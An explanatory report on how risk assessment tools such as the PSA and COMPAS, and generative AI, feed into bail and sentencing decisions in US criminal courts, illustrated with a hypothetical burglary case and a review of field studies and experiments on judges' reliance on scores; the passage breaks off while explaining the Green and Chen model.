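# AI influence on judges in criminal cases and accountability for AI-assisted investigations

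## What does AI do in a criminal case, and when is its influence on a judge undue?

In criminal courts, "artificial intelligence" (AI) refers loosely to several different kinds of software. The longest established is the risk assessment instrument, which scores how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, usually from a few recorded facts. *Risk Assessment Landscape*, a page from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, describes these tools as widely used at various points in a criminal case. Generative AI, chiefly large language models, is much newer and produces text, images, audio or video on request. Other programs match faces, transcribe recordings or search documents. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, also lists triaging cases, evaluating evidence and assembling documents as present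 or proposed uses.

Their review nevertheless covers only risk assessment, because researchers can check a prediction against whether the defendant missed a hearing or was arrested again. They have no comparable way to check whether a legal opinion is correct.

### One burglary, from the camera to the sentence

In a hypothetical American county, somebody forces the back door of a closed pharmacy one night in March and leaves with cash and pills. A camera over the till records a face. A detective runs a still from the footage through face recognition software, which compares it with the county's booking photographs and returns a ranked list of look-alikes. Daniel Marsh, aged 22, is at the top of the list. The county has his photograph from an old shoplifting case. The detective shows his photograph to a neighbour, who thinks she saw him that night, and officers arrest him the next day.

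A body camera records Marsh's arrest. Generative AI turns the audio into a draft police report, and the officer changes a few lines and signs it. A prosecutor reads the report and charges Marsh with burglary. Marsh soon appears before a judge, who must decide whether he waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what conditions. This is the bail decision, though money is only one possible condition. The judge has Marsh's risk scores, the county's recommendation for scores like his, and a short brief arguing for detention, which the prosecutor wrote with a language model's help.

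At the trial, months later, the judge rules on whether the jury may hear the neighbour's identification, and the jury (in some cases the judge alone) decides whether the state has proved its case. After a conviction, a probation officer prepares a presentence report, which in some states includes results from another risk assessment instrument. The judge then sets the sentence and gives reasons for it, possibly working from a first draft that a language model wrote.

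Software has played a part at nearly every stage, but much of its output reaches the judge as a person's evidence. The judge sees the face match as a neighbour's identification and the generated report as an officer's signed account. If the match was wrong, the judge may find it hard to tell, and the case may end in an accountability gap, where a wrong occurs and nobody has to explain it, correct it or bear its consequences.

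AI output that reaches the judge takes four forms. A score is a prediction about the defendant. A recommendation is an action that the tool or its guidelines suggest, such as release with a monthly phone call, and it reflects someone's view of how much risk the community should tolerate. An argument is openly partisan, and the judge can expect the other side to reply. A draft decision differs from the other three because it is written in the judge's voice and the parties usually have no chance to answer it before the judge signs.

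A risk score is separate from the recommendation based on it. San Francisco adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a US pretrial instrument, in May 2016. Skog and Lacoe's *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* describes a separate local policy, the Decision-Making Framework, that translates the score into a recommendation to the judge. The courts, the sheriff and the district attorney helped develop this framework. Another county could use the same formula with a stricter framework, and Marsh would then receive the same score but a harsher recommendation. A judge who departs from the recommendation, which is called an override, may therefore disagree with the local policy but not with the prediction.

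### How the PSA works

The PSA is a public formula. Arnold Ventures, a US philanthropy, built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to the *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide, and APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists many counties and cities besides. (APPR, or Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, is a programme that helps courts to adopt the tool.)

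The PSA uses nine factors, according to APPR's *How the PSA Works*: age at arrest; whether the current offence is violent; whether another charge was pending; earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions; missed court dates in the past two years; older missed court dates; and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Different combinations of these factors predict failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. Each factor carries points based on how strongly it is related to the outcome. The totals for failure to appear and for new arrest are converted to scales from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. The total for a new violent arrest determines whether a violence flag is present or absent.

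Marsh has one misdemeanour conviction, for the shoplifting. Fourteen months ago he missed a hearing in that case, and the court issued a warrant. He has no pending charge and has never served a sentence. Under the *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), published by the Arizona courts, an offence is violent if the person causes or attempts physical injury by force, so breaking into an empty shop does not qualify. The conviction and the missed hearing therefore count against him in the failure-to-appear score, which has four factors. Those two and his age count against him in the new-arrest score, which has seven factors. One of the five factors behind the violence flag also counts against him.

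Staff may use only official adult records, and nothing that Marsh tells them in an interview. The scores don't take into account his job, his reason for missing the hearing, or the strength of the evidence. The formula takes the arrest as given, so Marsh's scores would be the same even if the face match picked out the wrong man. People have to provide the other information. In Fresno County, California, the handout *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* describes the judge as considering both lawyers' arguments and the person's circumstances along with the scores.

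### How COMPAS works

COMPAS is a proprietary instrument for sentencing and corrections, and much of it concerns treatment and supervision. Northpointe, now trading as equivant, first developed it in 1998. In Michigan, a probation agent completes the assessment as part of the presentence interview, according to the Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017). The judge can then read a grid of the defendant's needs, such as substance abuse or unstable housing, with suggestions for supervision. The department states that it does not use the results to recommend prison over community supervision. Judges in other courts have seen the actual risk scores at sentencing.

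The risk score begins as a weighted sum. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the company's formula for violent reoffending, which in slightly tidier notation reads:

raw score = −(w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocation and education) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

Each w is a weight. A greater age lowers the score; a record of violence, trouble with work or schooling, and breaches of earlier supervision raise it. The last three inputs are scales that each combine the answers to several questions, which explains a long-running dispute about how complicated COMPAS is. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) reported that COMPAS predicted no better than lay people did. The company, equivant, objected among other things to the paper's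 description of a model with 137 inputs. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* put the number at six and stated that most of the 137 items measure needs. Six may well be the right number of terms in the formula. But according to the company's manual, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), 25 items feed into the general risk scale and 28 into the violent one, so a defendant looking for a mistyped answer has more than six answers to check.

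The software next converts the raw score to a decile, a rank from 1 to 10 against a norm group of other offenders. Ranks of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In the guide's composite norm group of 7,381 people, a raw score of 0.1 for general reoffending falls in decile 7, which is medium, and a raw score of 0.3 falls in decile 8, which is high. A decile of 8 means that roughly seven in ten of the norm group had lower scores, not that the person has an 80 per cent chance of committing a new offence. The guide warns that the rank has meaning only in relation to the norm group, so a dangerous man could rank low against a group of unusually violent offenders.

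Outsiders cannot confirm that the software uses the formula in the documents. In records from Broward County, Florida, Rudin and colleagues found that age did not have the linear effect the company describes. In their reconstruction, each extra year of age lowers the general score by about 0.056 up to age 33, and by less than half that after 50. If they are right, the step from 0.1 to 0.3, which changes medium to high, is equivalent to an age difference of less than four years for a man in his twenties. They call their reconstruction a conjecture because only the company could verify it.

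Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most risk assessment instruments in use rest on classical statistics, and that the weights of the PSA appear to come from logistic regression, a standard way of estimating how much each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. They found only one deployed tool that uses advanced machine learning, and it served Pennsylvania's parole board. The statistical formulas are only moderately accurate. A systematic review they cite covered six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, and found values between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one person who will go on to fail and one who will not, an instrument rates the first as riskier about two times in three.

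Research on how judges respond to PSA scores is poor evidence of how they respond to a brief from a language model, and vice versa, because the PSA is a fixed formula. It gives the same score for the same record every time and cannot write a persuasive paragraph.

### Automation bias, anchoring and hallucination

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary information, or despite having it. Suppose the county's framework recommends detention, and Marsh's lawyer gives the judge a hospital record showing that Marsh was in surgery on the day of the missed hearing. The judge shows automation bias if they follow the recommendation without weighing the record, but not if they weigh it and still detain him.

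Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they saw first, even when that number is irrelevant. A judge who reads a decile score of "8 out of 10" before considering the length of a sentence may choose a longer one than they otherwise would, even though the score is not measured in months.

A hallucination is a false statement that generative AI presents as fact, such as a citation to a precedent that does not exist. Language models produce plausible text, so an invented precedent can have a realistic name, court and year. The PSA does not hallucinate, but it can reproduce a clerk's error.

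### When influence is undue

A tool's influence on a judge is not a fault in itself, since courts hold hearings so that judges can change their minds. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, explain that a good judge must be open to compelling arguments without always siding with the most convincing advocate. Their experiments test language models rather than people as judges, but they start from a standard in the ordinary law of fair hearings. Marsh's missed hearing is a sound reason to doubt that he will return to court. If the judge had overlooked it and the score brought it to light, a stricter condition might well be the better decision. The size of a tool's effect, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as modest at most so far, therefore does not determine whether the influence was proper.

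Influence is undue when it moves a decision for reasons other than the merits, when it displaces the judge's own assessment, or when the parties cannot test it. Any one of these is enough. (Contract law has a doctrine of the same name, which is a separate matter.)

The prosecutor's brief can sway the judge for reasons unrelated to the merits. If the judge would release Marsh after reading a plain version but detain him after reading one polished by a language model, with the same facts and genuine precedents in both, the prose has changed the decision. An expensive lawyer can have the same effect, and courts have long tolerated that. The test does not single out AI, though cheap software could make the problem more common. A hallucinated precedent is a simpler case, because a decision that depends on it rests on law that does not exist.

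The worry with an AI-drafted decision is that the judgment may not be the judge's own. If a judge who has not worked through the file asks a language model for sentencing remarks, receives a fluent draft that imposes three years, and signs it after correcting only the spelling of Marsh's name, the influence is undue. Three years may be a defensible sentence, but nobody with authority to sentence Marsh has weighed his case. Agreement with the draft does not by itself show undue influence, since a judge who had already worked through the file and reached three years would sign the same page.

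A COMPAS score is hard to test because the defence cannot redo the calculation without the weights. Marsh's lawyer may still be able to check the recorded answers for mistakes, which is worth doing because Rudin and colleagues point to documented cases in which wrong criminal histories produced wrong scores. A lawyer can redo the calculation for a PSA score. If Marsh had been in another county's jail on the day of the hearing he missed, for example, the scoring manual would exclude the missed date, and the defence could show the judge the corrected total. A judge's private hunch is as closed to inspection as a secret formula, but it is not presented in court as a number with scientific backing, and the judge still has to defend the result with reasons that a higher court can review.

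### What sets criminal cases apart

A criminal court can take away a person's liberty, even at the bail stage, when the law still presumes the person innocent, as APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* acknowledges. If the judge releases Marsh and he disappears, everyone involved will hear of the mistake, but nobody will find out if the judge jails a man who would have come back. A judge who fears blame therefore has a reason to go along with a high score, whether or not the score is accurate.

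At trial the state bears the burden of proof, and the defendant doesn't have to prove anything. A risk score has no place in that proof because it describes how people with similar records have behaved, which is not evidence of who forced the pharmacy door. A face match is relevant to that question, but if the court treats the match as settled and expects Marsh to explain it, the court has shifted the burden to him without anyone deciding to.

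Finally, judges should give their own reasons for their decisions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a sentencing judge to consider COMPAS risk scores. The court relied on the judge's explanation that other, independent factors supported his use of the scores, so they had not been determinative, according to a passage reproduced by the Michigan Department of Corrections. Such reasons give the defendant something to challenge on appeal, but they are weaker evidence of what influenced the judge, who may sincerely list sufficient grounds for a sentence that would have been shorter without the score. Measuring that influence requires comparing decisions that judges make with and without a score.

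## Do risk scores change what judges decide in real cases?

Researchers who study risk scores in working courts measure three things: how often judges' decisions match the tool's recommendation (agreement), how much seeing the tool changes their decisions (influence), and how much seeing it reduces their errors (improvement). A high rate of agreement doesn't show that the tool changes decisions or reduces errors.

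Suppose the judge in Daniel Marsh's county decides 100 bail cases without seeing the PSA recommendations, and they match her decisions in 70. The tool cannot have influenced her, but her decisions and the formula both tend to favour release for people with short records. The county then shows her the recommendations for the next 100 cases, which are much like the earlier ones, and the number of matches rises to 71. The recommendations have changed about one decision in a hundred, though an official who has only the second figure may well announce that the judge follows the tool seven times out of ten.

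Chance also accounts for some of the agreement between judges and risk tools. If a judge releases 75 of 100 defendants and the tool recommends release for 65, they would agree in about 57 or 58 cases even if their decisions were unrelated.

Error rates can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose the judge makes 20 mistakes in 100 cases without the tool, some by detaining people who would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble, and some by releasing people who did not. With the tool, she changes ten decisions, correcting five mistakes and making five new ones, so she still makes 20. The tool has changed the result for ten people, but anyone looking only at the error rate would conclude that she had ignored it.

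### The Dane County trial

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the first field randomised trial of a risk assessment instrument's effect on judges tested the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai and colleagues published an analysis of the trial in 2023. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a slightly updated version of the trial's interim data and appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

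At a first hearing in Dane County, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit, and cash bail. The researchers randomly chose which hearings would include the PSA scores and the local framework's recommendation based on them. They worked out the recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it. These recommendations correspond to the sealed envelopes in the invented example. The table shows what happened in the 1,891 cases, with percentages calculated from the case counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published.

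| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail where the recommendation was cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail where the recommendation was a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

Most of the judge's agreement with the PSA's recommendations did not depend on seeing them. Seeing the PSA increased agreement by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), which is unlikely to be due to chance. That is a net change of roughly 53 decisions in 948. The overall rate of cash bail barely moved because the judge imposed it more often where the framework called for it and less often where it didn't.

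Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in the treatment group followed the PSA 70 per cent of the time. But in the 2024 version of the trial paper, 70 per cent is the figure for hearings where the judge had not seen the PSA. It therefore measures how often judges already agreed with the formula, not how often they followed its advice.

Measuring improvement is harder, because nobody can observe how a person would have behaved on a signature bond if the judge imposed cash bail instead. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Randomisation gets round part of it. The misclassification rate, which is the share of all decisions that were mistaken, has two parts:

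errors = (signature bond, and the person misbehaved) + (cash bail, though the person would have behaved on a signature bond)

The court's records show how many cases fall in the left-hand bracket but not how many fall in the right-hand one. However, the right-hand bracket equals everyone who would behave on a signature bond, minus those who received one and did behave. Since the researchers sorted cases at random, the share of people who would behave should be the same with and without the PSA, and it cancels out in the comparison. This leaves only things the court can count:

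change in errors = (change in the share who received signature bonds and misbehaved) − (change in the share who received signature bonds and behaved)

Suppose that without the tool, 75 of every 100 people receive signature bonds, of whom 15 misbehave and 60 don't. With the tool, 75 still receive them, but 12 misbehave and 63 don't. Errors fall by six per 100 people, though nobody knows how the other 25 in either group would have behaved on a signature bond.

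Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests, and found no significant improvement from showing the judge the PSA. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the result holds across gender and race. The tool may still have affected accuracy, because if only fifty or so decisions changed on balance, even a fairly good set of changes would be hard to distinguish from noise.

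A stricter policy of obeying the tool would probably have made matters worse. The framework called for cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, against the judge's 25 per cent. When Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the recommendation had decided every case, the error rate for missed court dates and for new violent arrests was significantly higher than the judge's, with or without the PSA. The main reason was needless cash bail for people who would have behaved. (They also tried a large language model as a substitute for the judge, and it too classified cases worse. That is a finding about replacing judges, and it has no bearing on how judges respond to text that a model writes.)

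These findings may not hold elsewhere, because they come from one county, Dane County, in a state without commercial bail bondsmen. The type of bail also does not determine whether someone is jailed, since some people pay cash bail and are released, and people given a signature bond may be held at another authority's request. The analysis leaves out other conditions that the judge can impose, such as monitoring or drug tests, so a judge who responded to a high score by ordering weekly drug tests would appear uninfluenced.

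The trial's design may also have altered how responsive the judge was. The researchers randomised hearings, so the same judge could handle one case with the PSA and the next without it. They modelled each case as having two possible decisions, one with the recommendation and one without, and assumed that neither depends on what the judge saw in other cases. But a judge who has read 300 PSA reports knows that a missed hearing in the past two years raises the score, and may give missed hearings more weight in a case without a report. If so, the tool would also influence decisions in the group without reports, and the measured difference between the groups would be too small.

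How often judges see the tool could also matter. A judge who gets a report in only some cases may read it with more curiosity than she would after five years of seeing one in every file, or she may treat it as a short experiment that need not change her habits. These reactions would bias the result in opposite directions. Randomising judges or whole courts would reduce the spillover between cases but require many more judges, since a few unusually strict ones in one group could outweigh the effect. Researchers can hardly keep the trial secret from the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues could require only that arrestees not know whether the judge had a recommendation, so that the PSA could affect their behaviour solely through the judge's decision.

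### Kentucky: a new recommendation for an old score

The judge in Dane County received scores and a recommendation together, so the trial cannot show which of them changed decisions. A change in Kentucky law came close to separating their effects. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied bail decisions there between 2011 and 2013. Officers scored defendants with a state checklist, the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reproduces the checklist, which had 12 yes-or-no questions and a maximum of 24 points. A pending case added seven points, far more than any other item. Totals up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. The officer told a judge the risk level by phone, but not the points, and the judge usually decided within a few minutes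 without the defendant present.

In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring did not change. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk."

This law changed judges' decisions even though the risk levels were already available to them, which suggests that a recommendation does more than inform judges about risk. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, before and after the law, in a dataset of about 131,000 cases. Before the law, judges set no money bail in about 31 per cent of the low- and moderate-risk cases. The law raised that share by 15 percentage points, or about half, while decisions about high-risk defendants hardly changed.

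The same law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some of them may not have asked about before. Part of the rise could therefore come from judges hearing a prediction for the first time. To separate this from the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants on either side of the border between 13 points ("moderate" risk) and 14 ("high" risk). After the law, a defendant just below the border was 13.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than one just above it. Before the law, the gap was already 6.1 percentage points, because "moderate" sounded better than "high" and defendants just above the border more often had felony records. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 7.6 percentage points attributable to the recommendation.

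The border between low and moderate risk provided a check because the label changes there but the recommendation does not. The jump at that border was somewhat smaller before the law than after it, which implied that judges had been using the risk levels in about 81 per cent of cases. Correcting for this reduced the effect of the recommendation from 7.6 to 6.2 percentage points, on a base rate of 16 per cent. The 2025 version therefore puts the increase for cases near the border at 30 to 40 per cent and treats 50 per cent as an upper bound. McKay's account and others that still give 50 per cent rely on the older estimate.

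A simpler test supports the same conclusion. Judges can tell without a checklist that people arrested for a misdemeanour with no risk factors are low risk. In the 2024 version, their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

Albright attributes the change to blame, because after June 2011 a judge whose released defendant went on to commit a violent offence could point to the legislature. The pattern in the data fits this account, but court records don't contain judges' motives, and judges may instead have read the statute's recommendation as the legislature's view of acceptable risk and tried to follow it. Whether the influence was undue depends on which explanation is right. A judge who releases Marsh because someone else will take the blame is influenced by something other than the merits of his case, even if release is the right result,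 but a judge who gives weight to the legislature's view has done nothing improper. Neither explanation involves automation bias, because the prediction was the same as before.

The law also helped white defendants more than Black defendants. In the 2024 analysis, white defendants' chance of avoiding money bail rose by 17.5 percentage points, and Black defendants' by 9.4. Before the law, judges had treated Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores similarly. Afterwards a gap of about ten points opened between them even though the recommendation was identical, so a county that audited only the checklist for bias would have missed it. Most of the gap arose because judges in places with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, rather than because individual judges applied it differently by race.

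### Virginia: a sentencing tool with a fading effect

Virginia introduced a risk assessment instrument for sentencing in 2003 to identify low-risk people whom judges could divert from prison or jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac studied its use. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, the study's main findings were that judges often overrode the instrument's recommendations and that the recommendations' impact declined over the years.

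Judges in Virginia seem to have relied on the tool less as it became routine, contrary to a common fear about such tools. Possible reasons include judges losing interest, judges noticing cases where the tool was wrong, and new judges arriving who had no part in its introduction. The review does not establish which of these is right. The average could also have fallen even if some judges came to depend on the tool, because others stopped reading it.

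Age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when Virginia judges would depart from the tool's recommendation. Departures linked to the first three tended towards leniency, but Black defendants received longer sentences than the tool's advice would imply. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias against an out-group may explain the racial difference. If so, some decisions that look like independent judgment were worse than following the tool's recommendation would have been.

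Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations to divert. In the simulation, fewer people went to prison or jail, sentences were shorter, and reoffending was slightly higher. They assumed that the people judges imprisoned would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. This could understate reoffending, since a judge may have imprisoned someone because of a threat or a relapse that the score does not record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the simulation as tentative for this reason.

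An override is harder to call a mistake at sentencing than at bail. In most places, a judge setting bail has to estimate whether the person will return to court and commit no crimes in the meantime. A sentencing judge may also consider punishment and deterrence, so a judge who believes a fraudster's low risk score may still impose a prison term.

### Which judges improve on the tool?

A judge who overrides a recommendation because she thinks the score is wrong about the defendant is claiming to predict better than the tool, unlike a judge who overrides it because she dislikes the county's policy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way to test that claim in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*.

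One study covers a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city and the version of its locally developed pretrial tool used from 2016 to early 2020. Judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and an automatic recommendation. The report also contained details the formula ignored, such as the defendant's address and a description of the charges. Release rates dropped sharply at the point where the recommendation changed from release to detention, so judges were paying attention to it. But they often overrode it, for defendants with low scores as well as high ones.

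Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that judges were not penalized for being more lenient than the county. If a judge released 80 defendants in 100, they estimated how many of the 80 with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested again, and compared that number with the judge's actual result. To estimate how detained people would have behaved, they relied on cases reaching judges more or less at random, which means that a strict judge's detained defendants resemble people whom a lenient colleague released.

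Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent, higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. Nearly 70 per cent of judges made overrides no better than random, while 10 per cent beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90 and 10 per cent figures in the abstract of the version published by the *Review of Economic Studies*. The sample is small, at 62 judges by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's count, so only about six judges beat the algorithm.

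Those few judges differed from the others in how they used information outside the formula. The less successful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors that predict a good deal. They were also more influenced by other cases. After hearing one in which a defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable benefit. In a survey, the successful judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, and the others attached far more to demographic factors such as race. The two groups had similar politics and years of experience, though the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The successful judges overrode no more often than the others, and the defendants in those cases looked similar on paper.

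These results seem to contradict the Dane County trial, in which the tool on its own did worse than the judge. But the studies tested different tools in different ways. Ben-Michael and colleagues assessed the county's full recommendation, including a threshold that produced much more cash bail than the judge thought necessary. Angelova and colleagues left out the threshold and tested only how well the algorithm ranks people by risk. A formula may rank defendants better than most judges do and still produce worse decisions if the local policy attached to it is too strict. In Dane County, a good judge had reason to override the policy even if she trusted the prediction.

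Both studies evaluate a decision by what the defendant did afterwards, which is too narrow a standard for this subject. Suppose Marsh's judge releases him against the recommendation because of the hospital record, and he then misses his next court date because his car breaks down. Her override would count as an error. Such bad luck averages out over many cases, so it doesn't explain the 90 per cent figure. But the figures measure how well judges predict what defendants will do, not whether they gave them a fair hearing.

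### Modest effects or large ones?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the effects are modest, based on the Dane County result, the high rate of overrides in several places and the decline in Virginia. They also find no sign of over-reliance in this evidence. They do not list Albright's paper, and its finding of a 30 to 50 per cent increase in lenient bail is hard to describe as modest.

Some of the conflict comes from the choice of denominator. In Kentucky, agreement with the recommendation rose by 15 percentage points from 31 per cent, and more than half of low- and moderate-risk defendants would still have faced money bail against the recommendation. In Dane County, agreement rose by 5.6 points from a much higher base. As a share of the existing disagreement, the two changes are similar. Disagreement fell from about 69 to 54 per cent of cases with a recommendation in Kentucky, and from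 about 30 to 24.5 per cent of cases in Dane County, a drop of roughly a fifth in both places. This comparison is rough because the tools and study designs differ and the Kentucky figure is the upper estimate. Even so, judges in the two places may have been about equally persuadable, although Kentucky's legislature asked for a far bigger change.

The size of the effect depends on the outcome measured. Albright measured whether the judge required money bail, but many defendants who face it pay and go home. The American Constitution Society (2018), a US legal organisation, reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky rose only from 63 to 67 per cent after risk assessment became mandatory. If judges had always followed the recommendation, it would have risen by 37 points. The same reform can therefore have a large effect on judges' decisions and a small one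 on the number of people in jail. The bail decision is the better measure of influence on judges. Defendants are better off released, but they would probably also benefit substantially from not having to pay several thousand dollars.

Kentucky's recommendation also came from a statute and pointed only towards leniency, where judges have the most to fear from a visible mistake. Dane County's framework often advised judges to be stricter than they wanted to be. If fear of blame keeps judges from releasing people, a recommendation to release removes an obstacle, while a recommendation to impose cash bail does little to help a judge who is already willing to release someone. There may be a similar effect in US immigration detention. Albright cites work by Hausman (2024) in which release rates fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their tool, but the tool's predictions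 changed at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the missing recommendations.

The older studies in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review do not settle whether risk scores change judges' decisions. The review cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues that combined 22 observational studies and found an odds ratio for incarceration of 0.63. The review calls this a small reduction, but if half of defendants would otherwise be locked up, it would lower that share to about 39 per cent, which few court administrators would consider small. A better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the strength of the evidence as low.

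Frequent overrides show that judges do not obey a tool blindly, but judges can still over-rely on it by following it when it is wrong and they have the means to notice. A judge could reject 30 recommendations in 100 because she dislikes the county's policy and still accept every one that rests on a clerk's error. To detect this, researchers need recommendations that they know are wrong. As Albright recounts, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied sentencing guidelines, an older and simpler way of turning facts about a case into a recommended sentence, and found cases in which people had made mistakes in the calculation. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low shifted the sentences that judges imposed. This shows that wrong recommendations can influence judges in real cases, but the result does not transfer directly to the PSA or COMPAS, because guidelines carry a legal authority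 that risk scores lack and the calculations were done by hand.

A trial might reconcile the modest findings with the large one if it gave some judges no tool, some a score alone, and some a score with a recommendation that was either more lenient or stricter than local practice. It would need to cover many judges over several years and record days in jail as well as the type of bail. Researchers could also check the recorded facts afterwards to see what judges had done with scores based on errors. This would test over-reliance without planting a false score in a real person's case.

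## What do experiments show about how a score affects judgment?

Court records can show that judges' decisions changed after courts adopted a risk tool, but not why. Experimenters get closer to the reasons by writing short descriptions of defendants, called vignettes, and showing the same ones to some people with a score and to others without it. Most of these studies recruited lay people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers built their own risk tools, which predicted about as well as the PSA and COMPAS, but the findings may not apply to either instrument.

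A judge could become stricter after seeing a high score for several reasons. The score may raise her own estimate of the risk, or it may make her care more about risk without changing that estimate. She may accept high scores more readily for some defendants than for others, or believe that she is supposed to follow the tool. A better way of displaying the score might help with the first problem, but it will do little if she believes she is supposed to follow the tool.

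### Does the score act as an anchor?

In a classic 2006 study by Englich and colleagues, experienced legal professionals shifted their sentences toward random numbers that had nothing to do with the case, as *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) recounts. In one experiment, the participants produced the number themselves by throwing two dice.

Any shift in a judge's decision toward a dice throw is a mistake, because the throw contains no information about the defendant. A risk score does contain some, so a judge who shifts toward it may simply be learning from it. To detect anchoring on a risk score, researchers have to separate the effect of seeing a number first from the sensible use of evidence.

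Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, varied when participants saw a risk assessment tool's estimate. The 531 lay participants read about people sentenced in Pennsylvania and estimated the chance that each had been arrested again within three years. For 25 of the cases, one group saw the description and the tool's estimate together. The other group gave an estimate from the description alone, then saw the tool's estimate and could revise their own.

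People who saw the score before answering gave estimates that differed from the tool's by 16.1 percentage points on average, compared with 13.3 points for people who answered first and then revised. Anchoring should have had the opposite effect, keeping the first group closer to the score. Accuracy was almost the same in both groups.

The absence of anchoring doesn't mean that the score had no influence. Researchers often measure influence as the share of the gap that a person closes:

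influence = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (tool's estimate − first estimate)

If someone first puts Daniel Marsh's risk at 60 per cent, sees a score of 40 per cent and settles on 50, they have moved halfway to the score, so its influence is 0.5. The average in this experiment was 0.37. The participants predicted less well than the tool, so most of them would probably have done better to move closer to its score. Their yes-or-no predictions of rearrest changed little, with 61.7 per cent matching the tool's before they saw its estimate and 65.4 per cent afterwards.

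People who answered first may have moved closer because committing to a figure made them notice the disagreement more clearly, or because they took the second question as a hint to revise. The experiment compared one percentage with another. It did not test whether a judge who reads "8 out of 10" then chooses a longer sentence in months, which would be closer to the effect of the dice.

### Does a score change what the judge cares about?

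A prediction is only one part of a decision, as Fogliato and colleagues illustrate with real sentences from the Pennsylvania records. Among people convicted of drug offences, judges incarcerated 68 per cent of those charged with felonies and 21 per cent of those charged with misdemeanours, although the two groups were rearrested at nearly the same rate (47 and 45 per cent). The judges were evidently considering the seriousness of the offence as well as the risk of reoffending.

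*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested whether a risk score improves the prediction without changing the rest of the decision, as supporters of risk tools generally assume. The experiment was run in May 2020 with 2,140 lay participants. About half considered criminal defendants awaiting trial, and the rest considered applicants for government home improvement loans. The tool showed a percentage risk and made no recommendation.

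It isn't enough to compare decisions with and without the tool, because people who detain more defendants after seeing scores may simply have learned that those defendants are riskier. Asking each participant for both an estimate and a decision would create another problem, since the question itself draws attention to risk. Green and Chen therefore asked a quarter of the participants only to predict and the others only to decide. They took the predictors' average estimate for each defendant as the risk that the deciders perceived, separately for people who saw the tool and people who did not. They then fitted a model that, leaving aside terms for repeated measurements, looks like this:

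log-odds of detention = a + (b × perceived risk) + (c × tool shown) + (d × perceived risk × tool shown)

"Tool shown" is 1 for people who saw the score and 0 for the others. If the score affects only predictions, c and d should both be zero, because people who perceive the same risk would make the same decision whether or not they saw the score. A positive c means people who see the tool are more cautious at every level of risk, and a positive d means they respond more strongly to increases in risk.

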